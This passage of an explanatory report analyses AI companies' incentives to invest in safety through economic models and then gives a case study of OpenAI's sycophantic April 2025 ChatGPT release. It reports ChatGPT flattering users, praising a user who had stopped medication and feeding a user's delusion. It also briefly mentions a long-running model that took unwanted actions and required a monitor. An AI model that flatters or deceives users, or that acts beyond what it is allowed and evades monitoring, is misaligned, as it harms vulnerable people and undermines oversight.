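A company that expects to bear only a quarter of the harm minimises s + 25/s instead. It spends $5 million on safety, and harm rises to $20 million. Compared with the spending level that is best for society, the company is $2.5 million better off and everyone else is $7.5 million worse off.

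Now suppose that safeguards also drive away subscribers, so that the company loses three dollars in revenue for each dollar it spends on safety. The company then minimises 4s + 25/s, spends $2.5 million and leaves $40 million of harm.

| What the company takes into account | Safety spending | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| All the harm | $10 million | $10 million |
| A quarter of the harm | $5 million | $20 million |
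| A quarter of the harm, plus lost revenue | $2.5 million | $40 million |
| All the harm, plus lost revenue | $5 million | $20 million |

As with Learned Hand's formula, how much the company should spend on safety depends on how much of the lost revenue is also a loss to users. If none of it is, the company should still spend $10 million, four times what it does. If all of it is, the company should spend $5 million, twice what it does.

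Making the company pay for all the harm would raise its safety spending to $5 million. That is the right amount if the users' loss is real, but only half of what is needed if it isn't. In that case, courts would have to charge the company four times the harm it did to raise its spending to $10 million.

Revenue can also encourage safety. If each dollar spent on safeguards brought in 75 cents of extra revenue from customers who valued them, a company that bore only a quarter of the harm would voluntarily spend $10 million. Businesses that buy AI to write their software may well reward safety in this way, at least where an error would hurt them.

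The size of the shortfall depends on how quickly harm falls as safety spending rises. If harm is 100/s, where s is safety spending, a company that bears a quarter of the harm spends half of the ideal amount. If harm fell with the square of spending, it would spend 63%. The example assumes that the company knows how spending affects harm, that it spends every dollar usefully, that injuries can be valued in money, and that changes in the number of users matter only through revenue. It leaves out rivals, which can make the shortfall larger or smaller.

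### Competition that raises spending

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI company, the provider, that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses. These businesses might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such mistakes cost the agencies money through fines or damage to their reputation. The provider does not pay for the mistakes directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

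The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each agency separately over the price of access. Next, the agencies decide how much safety training to add for their own purposes. Last, they choose how much to sell, knowing that a larger total supply will push prices down. At each step, everyone maximises profit. An agency's cost per unit sold is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

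The variable n is the amount of safety data the provider has used, and k is the amount the agency adds. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because general data suits an agency's needs less well than the agency's own data. A larger β means accidents fall faster as data accumulates. The parameter b sets how expensive imperfect training is, and a is the cost that would remain after perfect training. If β is 1, the part of the cost that depends on safety has the same shape as 100/s in the earlier example.

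Tsoy finds that the competing agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more. It counts those sales as a gain, even though they only move business from other agencies. Under Tsoy's formulas, five agencies whose services are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) aim for 1.9 times the level of safety that would maximise their joint profit when β equals 1.

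This result counts against the claim that competition always erodes safety, but joint profit is a low standard. Tsoy also uses a broader one, market welfare, which adds what consumers gain from their purchases. By that standard, the five agencies' safety targets are about 9% too high, while those of two agencies with less similar services (0.5 on the same scale) are about 13% too low. Market welfare still omits injuries to consumers that the agencies don't have to pay for. When Tsoy includes these in an appendix, the ideal level of safety usually rises, though it can fall if much of the harm is unavoidable, because cheaper production leads to more sales and therefore more accidents. Extra competitors also reduce each agency's sales, and therefore its benefit from a safer chatbot.

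The provider has a different problem. Its training helps every agency, but bargaining lets it keep only part of the benefit. If it captures half of the gain from each deal, charges by subscription, and ρ is 0.5, it uses only a quarter as much safety data as would maximise joint profit. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but each one negotiates alone. As long as the agencies are also investing in safety, they make up the difference themselves, so total safety does not fall but costs more than necessary. If they invest nothing, the shortfall remains and total safety is lower.

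In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never lowers safety, whether it applies to the provider or to the agencies. A standard that demands less than they would have done anyway changes nothing. A stricter one raises investment but cuts profits, and a very strict one may lead agencies to give up the technology or drive the provider out of the market. Moving part of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider doesn't affect safety, because the provider passes the cost on in its fees.

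These conclusions apply to frequent, fairly small errors that become steadily rarer with more training. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that the agencies are alike, that AI changes their costs only slightly, and that regulators enforce the rules perfectly. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety training never makes the AI model less useful. The analysis therefore fits a company that sells to businesses better than it fits ChatGPT, which OpenAI offers directly to the public and which might lose users if it became stricter.

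### How a weak rule can reduce safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a similar model in which weak minimum standards can backfire. One developer makes a general-purpose AI model, and one specialist adapts it, for instance for medical use. They agree in advance how to divide the revenue. The developer then brings the product to safety level x, at a cost of x², and the specialist raises it to y, at a cost of (y − x)². In the simplest version, revenue equals y, so buyers pay for every improvement in safety.

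If the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, for a total of 0.5, and each makes a profit of 0.1875. Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist, but not the developer, to ensure a level of at least 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The developer can now add nothing, because the law obliges the specialist to reach 0.49 even without help. The specialist complies because it still makes a small profit of 0.0049. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the product's safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

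A weaker minimum of 0.38 does more damage. The developer still gains by doing nothing, and safety falls by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every version of this simple game in which both companies receive part of the revenue, some weak minimum will backfire. A minimum at or above the safety level reached without regulation cannot backfire.

The two papers differ over how a business that adapts an AI model responds when the developer cuts back on safety. In Tsoy's paper, each business aims for a certain total level of safety and already makes up for any shortfall, so a weak rule gives the developer no new opportunity to cut back. In Laufer and colleagues' paper, the business adds the same amount of safety however little the developer has done. The developer knows this, and without the rule it would lose revenue by cutting back. Which paper is more realistic depends on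 whether a business such as a hospital would fix a poor AI model or only add its usual checks.

Safety rules for both companies can leave everyone better off. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must raise it to 1, each makes a profit of 0.25, and the product is twice as safe as it was without regulation. A promise between the companies would not have achieved this, because the specialist would have saved money by breaking it once the developer had done its share. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

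### The race to be first

In both of these models, a company has time to improve its product before selling it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models a race in which only the first team to build a powerful AI succeeds. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but when μ is small, a team can overtake a more capable one by choosing a lower s.

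Unlike a single company, the teams also mind losing, to a degree measured by their *enmity*, e. When e is 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In a commercial race, e could stand for how much a company loses by coming second.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

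s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. The following results come from the formulas in the paper with μ set to 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
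| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams in their model take more risks when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Suppose every team's capability is public and enmity is 1, meaning that each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. A leader with an advantage of 0.3 then chooses a safety level of 0.3, which creates a 70% risk of disaster. AI companies publish test scores when they release a model, so their situation is closer to this one than to one where teams know nothing about capabilities.

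The teams in this model take these risks even though a disaster would be as bad for them as for anyone else, so making companies pay for the harm they do would not be enough to stop such a race. But the race in the model ends when one team wins, and the model leaves out customers, courts and regulators. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which a company that loses one round can win the next. They also ask why pharmaceutical companies, which gain a great deal by reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost of failure.

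### When rivals can afford to be careful

Askell and colleagues treat caution as a cooperation problem. They use a table of payoffs to two companies, each of which can be careful or careless. Company B's payoffs mirror company A's, which, with invented numbers, might be as follows.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 8 | 0 |
| A is careless | 10 | 3 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by being careless. The same is true for B, so both are careless and earn 3 each, when they could have earned 8 each by being careful. Now suppose that customers punish a company that is careless while its rival is careful, so that it earns 6 instead of 10. If A thinks that B will be careful with probability p, it expects to earn 8p by being careful and 6p + 3(1 − p) by being careless. A therefore expects to earn more by being careful if p is above 0.6.

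This illustrates two of the five conditions that, according to Askell and colleagues, make cooperation more likely: each company trusts the other to be careful, and each gains little by taking advantage of the other's caution. The other three are that the companies gain a lot when both are careful, that a company loses little if it alone is careful, and that both do badly when neither is careful. The conditions reinforce one another, since a company has more reason to trust a rival that would gain less from being careless.

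Companies cooperate more easily when they deal with each other repeatedly, because each can respond to a rival's carelessness by being careless itself in the next round. But this works only if companies can see what their rivals are doing, and outsiders find it hard to tell whether a laboratory has cut its testing short. A company may also become careless without deciding to. Askell and colleagues compare two schemes in which an industry set its own safety standards. The scheme run by American nuclear power operators has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose penalties.

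Companies can agree to be careful and still compete on everything else. In 2018 OpenAI went further and promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Such a promise reassures rivals only if they believe it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does, which is how a company behaves when it expects that its rivals won't match its caution.

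### From the models to a real company

None of these papers estimates how much any AI company spends on safety or how much harm that spending prevents. They work out what follows from certain assumptions, and their results depend heavily on those assumptions. Competition raises spending on safety if customers reward it, but lowers it if precautions mainly slow the company down. Evidence from other industries is also mixed. Trout reports that one study found more investment in pollution control in industries with fewer competitors, but later work contradicted it.

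Each model is therefore most useful for decisions that fit its assumptions. Tsoy's model may fit a company correcting errors in software it sells to businesses. The race model better fits a laboratory deciding whether to delay a release while a rival catches up. The model of a single company that loses revenue with each safeguard fits a company considering making a popular chatbot less flattering, unless users come to value the change.

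The models also leave out motives other than profit. Askell and colleagues do not find it plausible that companies care only about money, but assume it to study a kind of worst case. Employees may refuse to work on a careless product, and founders may accept lower profits. Askell and colleagues add that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can help make it true.

An outsider also cannot infer a company's reasons from its safety budget. In the worked example, a company spends $5 million if it ignores three-quarters of the harm and loses no revenue. It also spends $5 million if it takes all the harm into account and loses three dollars of revenue for each dollar spent. In the second case, $5 million is the right amount if its users' loss is real. Both companies do the same harm, but only the first has neglected anyone. To tell them apart, an investigator would need each company's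 own forecasts of injuries and lost revenue, and would have to find out where its former subscribers went.

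## The case that safeguards keep improving and that profit helps pay for them

OpenAI and Anthropic argue that selling AI can make it safer. They say a company that sells a service learns about dangers it would otherwise miss, and the revenue pays for research into reducing them. They also argue that if a careful company stopped selling, its customers would turn to less careful competitors.

### What companies learn from use

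OpenAI follows an approach called *iterative deployment*, in which it releases increasingly capable models, studies how people use each one, and applies the lessons to the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected AI to leap from solving toy problems to changing the world. It therefore treated even weak systems with great caution, and at first withheld GPT-2, its 2019 text generator. It now expects gradual progress, in which each system is similar enough to the next for the company to learn from it. If that is right, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

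Testers can easily miss a rare failure that many users will encounter. Suppose a chatbot fails dangerously in one conversation in a million. Testers who hold 10,000 typical conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. For a 95% chance, they would need about three million conversations. If 100 million users have one conversation each, about 100 of them will encounter it. Testers can improve their odds by deliberately searching for failures, but they have to guess where to look.

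OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, while employees were using a new model designed to work alone for very long periods, it took unwanted actions that OpenAI's tests had not caught. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that can interrupt its work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

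This is good evidence that use reveals faults that tests miss, but it comes from a small, closely watched group of employees and does not show that a company needs hundreds of millions of users to find those faults. In the invented example, a release limited to three million conversations would very probably expose the fault, with about three dangerous failures instead of 100. A company could rightly reply that three cases are too few to show whether a repair has worked, but it can widen access in steps.

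OpenAI's experience also casts some doubt on gradual progress. Its earlier models usually gave up when something blocked them, but this one often kept trying, so years of experience with the earlier models had not revealed the problem. OpenAI had cautioned that lessons from older models are "useful but not definitive". In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz strongly disagrees with several of the company's key assumptions, but considers its document strong if those assumptions are granted.

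According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objects to the burden of proof in the company's post, which he thinks favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, however, commits the company not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. This rule concerns severe dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and offers little protection against the harms that bereaved families describe in their lawsuits.

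### Are users test subjects?

People who use a model while its maker is still finding its faults are in a kind of trial. In a drug trial, doctors tell patients about the known risks, an ethics committee approves the plan, and a small group takes the drug first. Chatbot users have only accepted terms of service that few of them read, and bystanders have not agreed to anything.

The companies can answer that drug makers also learn from wide use. A side effect that strikes one patient in 100,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 3,000, and few people would conclude that the drug should have stayed off the market. This answer is fair for faults that nobody could have found earlier. But a drug maker must first satisfy a regulator that the benefits outweigh the known risks, and it must report serious side effects that emerge later. An AI company could voluntarily meet much of the objection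 by warning users about known faults and offering new models first to adults who choose to try them, though this would not protect bystanders.

### Does safety sell?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to large companies. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said. His sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, takes a similar view in WIRED's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. The article compares publishing a model's flaws to publishing crash-test results, which reassure buyers and push other manufacturers to improve. Some critics, however, suspect that Anthropic stresses AI's dangers to obtain regulation that suits it.

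The Amodeis' argument is convincing where the customer bears the cost of a failure, as the travel agencies do in Tsoy's analysis. But a bank that buys a model for its own chatbot has little reason to pay for better protection of teenagers who use the same developer's consumer chatbot, unless a scandal there would embarrass the bank too. The crash-test comparison is also imperfect. In the United States, a government agency and an insurer-funded institute crash different cars under the same conditions, so buyers can compare them, whereas AI companies mostly publish their own findings. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes Anthropic's new risk reports but notes that they rely largely on self-reporting.

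Investors might also reward safety. Before Anthropic's stock market listing, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggested that a premium valuation would show that the market prefers safety to speed. Private investors had already valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, compared with $852 billion for OpenAI. But Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown to $47 billion from $10 billion a year earlier, and investors would probably have paid for that growth even if the company had been careless. Mowshowitz finds that, in its prospectus, Anthropic plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If Anthropic expected investors to pay extra for caution, it would have had good reason to advertise that willingness.

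### Does revenue pay for safety?

Anthropic also values revenue for the research it makes possible. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. It says that commercial success "allows us to do research on frontier models", meaning the most capable ones, and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why safety research needs large models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how safety changes as models grow. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of the danger. Large models are expensive to train, so a company without revenue or generous backers cannot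 do this research.

Revenue makes safety spending possible but doesn't determine how much a company spends. At OpenAI, investors still cover part of the cost. Growth can cancel out the benefit of a larger safety budget. In the one-company model described earlier, doubling the safety budget halves the harm. If revenue doubles because the number of users doubles, and the company doubles its safety budget to match, each user is half as likely to be hurt but the number of victims stays the same. Published research does more good because it can protect the users of every company.

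### Leaving the market to worse companies

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues call Anthropic's strategy a "calculated bet". They argue that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers who care about safety to be among the leaders than to leave that position to others.

This argument has changed what Anthropic promises. In March 2023 the company said it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such commitments that year, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and said it was responding to what it had learned in more than two years of using it (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lists a commitment not to move ahead if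 doing so would be dangerous among those Anthropic abandoned.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, describes a "collective action problem" in which the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one developer paused to build safeguards and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet.

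Anthropic's firm promises to delay now depend on what its competitors do. The promises cover models that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a careless competitor is equally advanced, Anthropic does not promise to delay but would "strongly consider" doing so.

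The argument from worse rivals is simpler for consumer chatbots, because people who lose one can open another. Some will turn to open models, which anyone can download and run. Their makers cannot recall downloaded copies, and users can retrain those copies to remove safeguards.

### A withdrawal in numbers

Suppose the hypothetical chatbot with 100 million weekly users shuts down for the 13 weeks its engineers need to build a filter. This would prevent 1,300 serious harms on that service, each valued at $10 million, as before. Suppose also that half of all users, including half of those at risk, switch to a substitute. The other half go without, and each loses $4 of benefit a week, for a total of $2.6 billion over the 13 weeks. This estimate leaves out the company's lost revenue because it already includes the users' losses.

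If the substitute is r times as dangerous as the original, 650r harms will occur there instead. Closing is therefore worthwhile if

$10 million × (1,300 − 650r) > $2.6 billion

which is true when r is less than 1.6.

| Danger of the substitute (r) | Harms that move to it | Harms prevented on balance | Value of closing, after lost benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 325 | 975 | $7.15 billion |
| 1 | 650 | 650 | $3.9 billion |
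| 1.6 | 1,040 | 260 | $0 |
| 2 | 1,300 | 0 | −$2.6 billion |
| 3 | 1,950 | −650 | −$9.1 billion |

Whether closing the service is right depends on how dangerous the substitute is. Even if the service were worth twice as much to its users, closing it would be right unless the substitute were at least 1.2 times as dangerous. That ratio, r, could easily be below 1 for a stricter rival and above 2 for an open model without filters.

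The calculation also depends on which users switch. People who are emotionally dependent on a chatbot may be the most at risk and the most determined to find another. If 90% of those at risk switched, closing would be worthwhile only if r was below about 0.9. But switching would interrupt the very long conversations in which, as OpenAI admits, its safeguards can weaken. A company that defends itself by pointing to worse rivals should therefore have evidence of how dangerous those rivals are to the users it would lose.

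### Every company can point to a rival

Suppose four companies each believe they are the most careful. At least three are wrong, yet all four can use the others to justify staying in the market. But the presence of competitors would not excuse a company for harm it could foresee, just as a shopkeeper who sells petrol to a man muttering about arson would not be excused because there was another shop down the road.

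Anthropic's promises to delay are also hard to trigger. If each of four relevant competitors had an independent 80% chance of showing that it had contained catastrophic risk, there would be only a 41% chance that all four would do so. The assumption that powerful AI is coming regardless is also questionable, because each strong model gives competitors something to catch up with. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that research motivated by safety could speed up dangerous technology. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and initially used it for safety research instead of releasing it. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a critic's charge that the company's leaders had led early investors and staff to believe it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released models that it described as advancing the frontier.

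Anthropic answers that no single company can make the industry safe. It recommends that third parties, ideally through national regulation, judge the safety arguments of all leading developers. In the meantime, promises that depend on competitors' behaviour give each company some assurance that its caution will not let a competitor take the lead. GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for Anthropic to admit such constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. But GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

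Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues concede that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. They add that Anthropic still takes "full responsibility" for its actions, so by its own account, the competition that shapes its choices does not excuse them.

### Between running and closing

A company can switch off one feature, delay the next release or bar minors instead of closing a service. Suppose that minors are 5% of the chatbot's users but 20% of its victims. Barring them for 13 weeks would prevent 260 harms on that service. If half of the minors switched to an equally dangerous substitute, the ban would prevent a net 130 harms, worth $1.3 billion, and those who didn't switch would lose $130 million in benefits. The ban would prevent $10 of harm for each dollar of lost benefit, compared with $2.50 if the whole service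 closed. It would be worthwhile even if the substitute was almost 1.9 times as dangerous as the chatbot.

The companies can reply that restrictions also do harm, since age checks wrongly exclude some adults and a lonely teenager may lose a source of help. But in this example, wrongly excluding 2% of adults would add only about $50 million to the lost benefits if half of them found a substitute. OpenAI also accepts partial measures in principle. For future models whose risks outweigh their benefits, it suggests limiting access to trusted users, deploying in constrained environments, or releasing tools the AI has developed rather than the AI itself. The argument that rivals are worse is therefore a better reason to keep a service open than to offer it to everyone on the same terms.

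### Repairs after an injury

American courts generally do not let a jury treat a safeguard added after an injury as an admission that the company should have acted sooner. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot prove negligence, culpable conduct or a defective design by citing a later measure that would have made the injury less likely.

The rule exists for two reasons. First, a repair is weak evidence of earlier fault, because a careful company also learns from accidents. In 1869 an English judge, Baron Bramwell, rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". Second, if every repair counted as an admission of fault, a company facing a lawsuit might leave a defect in place until the case ended, and more people would be hurt.

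Rule 407 has limits that matter for AI companies. If a company disputes that a filter was feasible, the claimant may show that the company later installed one. The rule also covers only measures taken after the injury in question. A chatbot maker can update its service for everyone at once, so it may make a repair after one user's death but before another user's injury. Rule 407 does not keep that repair from the jury in the second user's case.

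California, where Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, has its own version of the rule. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court held that this version does not apply to strict liability claims. The judges thought it unrealistic to expect a mass producer to risk many more lawsuits by leaving its product unimproved just to keep evidence from a jury. The same reasoning could apply to a company with 100 million users.

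A later repair neither proves that a company was negligent nor excuses the earlier harm. Suppose a new filter cuts serious harms from 100 a week to 50. If the company already knew about the fault and could have started work ten weeks earlier, the delay allowed 500 serious harms that the filter would have prevented. The company may reply that repairs look obvious only in hindsight, and that its engineers had other faults to fix. That is a good answer if nobody had noticed the problem or if the engineers were busy with a more serious one, but not if the company knew about the problem and had them working on features to attract subscribers.

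## ChatGPT in 2025: did usage figures decide which model was released?

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. The decision to release it is unusually well documented. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, and OpenAI published two explanations of its own. The accounts agree on most events but differ on how clearly the company's testers had identified the problem before the release.

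### How version HH won

The model behind ChatGPT at the time was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024 and updated several times. In early 2023 the company had hired an audience measurement firm, which it later bought, to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalls that the tracking was controversial among colleagues who did not see why usage should matter. By April 2025 the rate at which users returned had become an important part of how the company judged updates. OpenAI's spokesperson defends the return rate as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

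For the April update, engineers trained many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users and compares how those users behave. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

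Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH by hand, which the company calls a "vibe check". A team member told the Times that HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team opened a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth or their welfare.

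OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a milder account. The company acknowledges that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Staff had, however, been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". OpenAI says it launched HH "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", a decision it now describes as "the wrong call".

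OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and complaints began at once. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT said the idea had potential. Other replies were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began replacing HH, which took about a day.

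The replacement was GG, the version from late March. OpenAI told users that it was "more balanced". But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not want to restore an earlier version because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessor.

### Why training on approval produces flattery

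When OpenAI trains a chatbot, the model writes replies to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

People sometimes approve of a reply because it agrees with them. Georgetown Law cites research published by Anthropic in 2023 that used 266 common misconceptions to test models trained to predict people's preferences. The models often rated a well-written reply that confirmed a misconception above an accurate one.

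A small calculation shows how such a signal can change a chatbot's behaviour abruptly. Suppose the total score is

(1 − w) × q + w × a

where q is the quality of a reply according to the other signals, a is the share of users who would approve of it, and w is the weight given to approval. Someone asks about a poor business plan. An honest reply has a quality of 0.9 and would please 60% of users, while a flattering one has a quality of 0.5 and would please 85%.

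| Weight on approval (w) | Score of honest reply | Score of flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.750 | 0.675 |
| 58% | 0.726 | 0.703 |
| 66% | 0.702 | 0.731 |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training favours flattery once the weight exceeds about 62%. Two changes that each add eight percentage points to a starting weight of 50% would look harmless when engineers tested them separately, but together they would make training favour flattery, even if no engineer wanted a flattering chatbot. OpenAI suspects that something similar happened with its own changes, which had each looked beneficial alone but in combination weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

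OpenAI could not rely on the A/B test to catch this fault, because the test measured much the same thing as the new signal. A model that had learned to win users' approval was bound to do well on it. Averages would also have hidden rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 70 people in a trial of 100,000 typical users. If HH had kept all 70 talking late into every night, its return rate would have risen slightly, which would have counted in its favour.

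It is still unclear why users hated a version that people in the trial had liked. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback. People may enjoy praise at first but tire of it when it is repeated. The users who complained most loudly may also not have been typical.

### What OpenAI already knew

OpenAI had encountered the underlying problem in 2020. The companion app Replika was running on OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

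Some of Krueger's colleagues thought adults should be free to use an app like Replika. Replika and OpenAI eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back had always been risky, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

She said this in hindsight, and she had tested a much older model. But the staff debate and the policy change took place at the time, so the concern predated the lawsuits. Sycophancy was also a familiar fault by 2025. A researcher had described the risk in 2021, Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI had published rules instructing its models not to be sycophantic.

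OpenAI also had more recent evidence. In autumn 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use the chatbot daily for a month. They wanted to know whether a new, humanlike voice made people more attached to ChatGPT. The voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

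That finding does not prove that heavy use harmed anyone, because lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more. But it should have made OpenAI wary of treating frequent use as a sign of success. If the heaviest users are also the worst off, a rise in return visits could mean that the product is more useful, that troubled people are becoming more dependent on it, or both. OpenAI admits that it was not yet using its research on emotional reliance when deciding on releases.

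OpenAI said in its May 2025 explanation that people had used ChatGPT less for deeply personal advice a year earlier. That may be true, but the Replika users had already shown what such reliance could look like. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders also received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it about a month before HH was released.

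### After the withdrawal

With GG restored, ChatGPT continued to flatter some users through the spring and summer. The Times found nearly 50 cases in which people had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. In one case, ChatGPT persuaded a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Reporters could not find every case, so these do not show how common such crises are, or how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway.

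OpenAI was in a poor position to know either, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. When its safety staff later analysed a sample, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, equivalent to 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. Altman spoke of "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told the Times that this may understate the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. That would be 40 to 120 million weekly users, though most of them may never come to harm.

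In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which outside tests found safer. Many users thought the new model cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again, and it kept the model in ChatGPT until February 2026. Paying did not verify a user's age, and Adam Raine had been a paying subscriber at 16, which weakens the defence that OpenAI was respecting the wishes of adults.

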